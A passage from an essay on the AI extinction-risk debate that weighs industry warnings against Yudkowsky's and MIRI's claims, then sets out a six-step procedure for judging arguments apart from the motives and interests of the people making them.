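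Even after those discounts, the warnings support an important part of Yudkowsky's case. People with money and careers at stake on the other side think that AI could kill everyone and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it, which is hard to explain by MIRI's payroll. But the warnings don't support everything he says. A risk of more than 10% in a decade is terrible but far from MIRI's figure of over 90%, and Pachocki objected to maximum speed but did not ask for the indefinite worldwide halt that Yudkowsky wants.

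### A procedure for readers

Personal details are hard to forget. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. It therefore helps to weigh the argument and the motive in a fixed order, which works equally well for an essay by Yudkowsky, a reply by Mechanize or a company's safety report.

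1. Read the argument, and the best reply to it, before looking up who pays either writer.
2. Mark the steps you can check yourself or have a competent friend check. Judge those on their merits and leave the writer's motives out of it.
3. Mark what you have to take on trust, such as an overall probability or a result that nobody has published. Ask whether anyone without a stake has seen the evidence.
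4. For those parts, estimate how often this person would say the same thing if it were false. Use their past record first, and their interests to fill the gaps. However biased they seem, don't end up believing the claim less than you did before they spoke, unless you think they would be likelier to say it if it were false.
5. Look for people who would rather the claim were false, and see whether any of them have come to accept it independently.
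6. Repeat the exercise for the writer you agree with.
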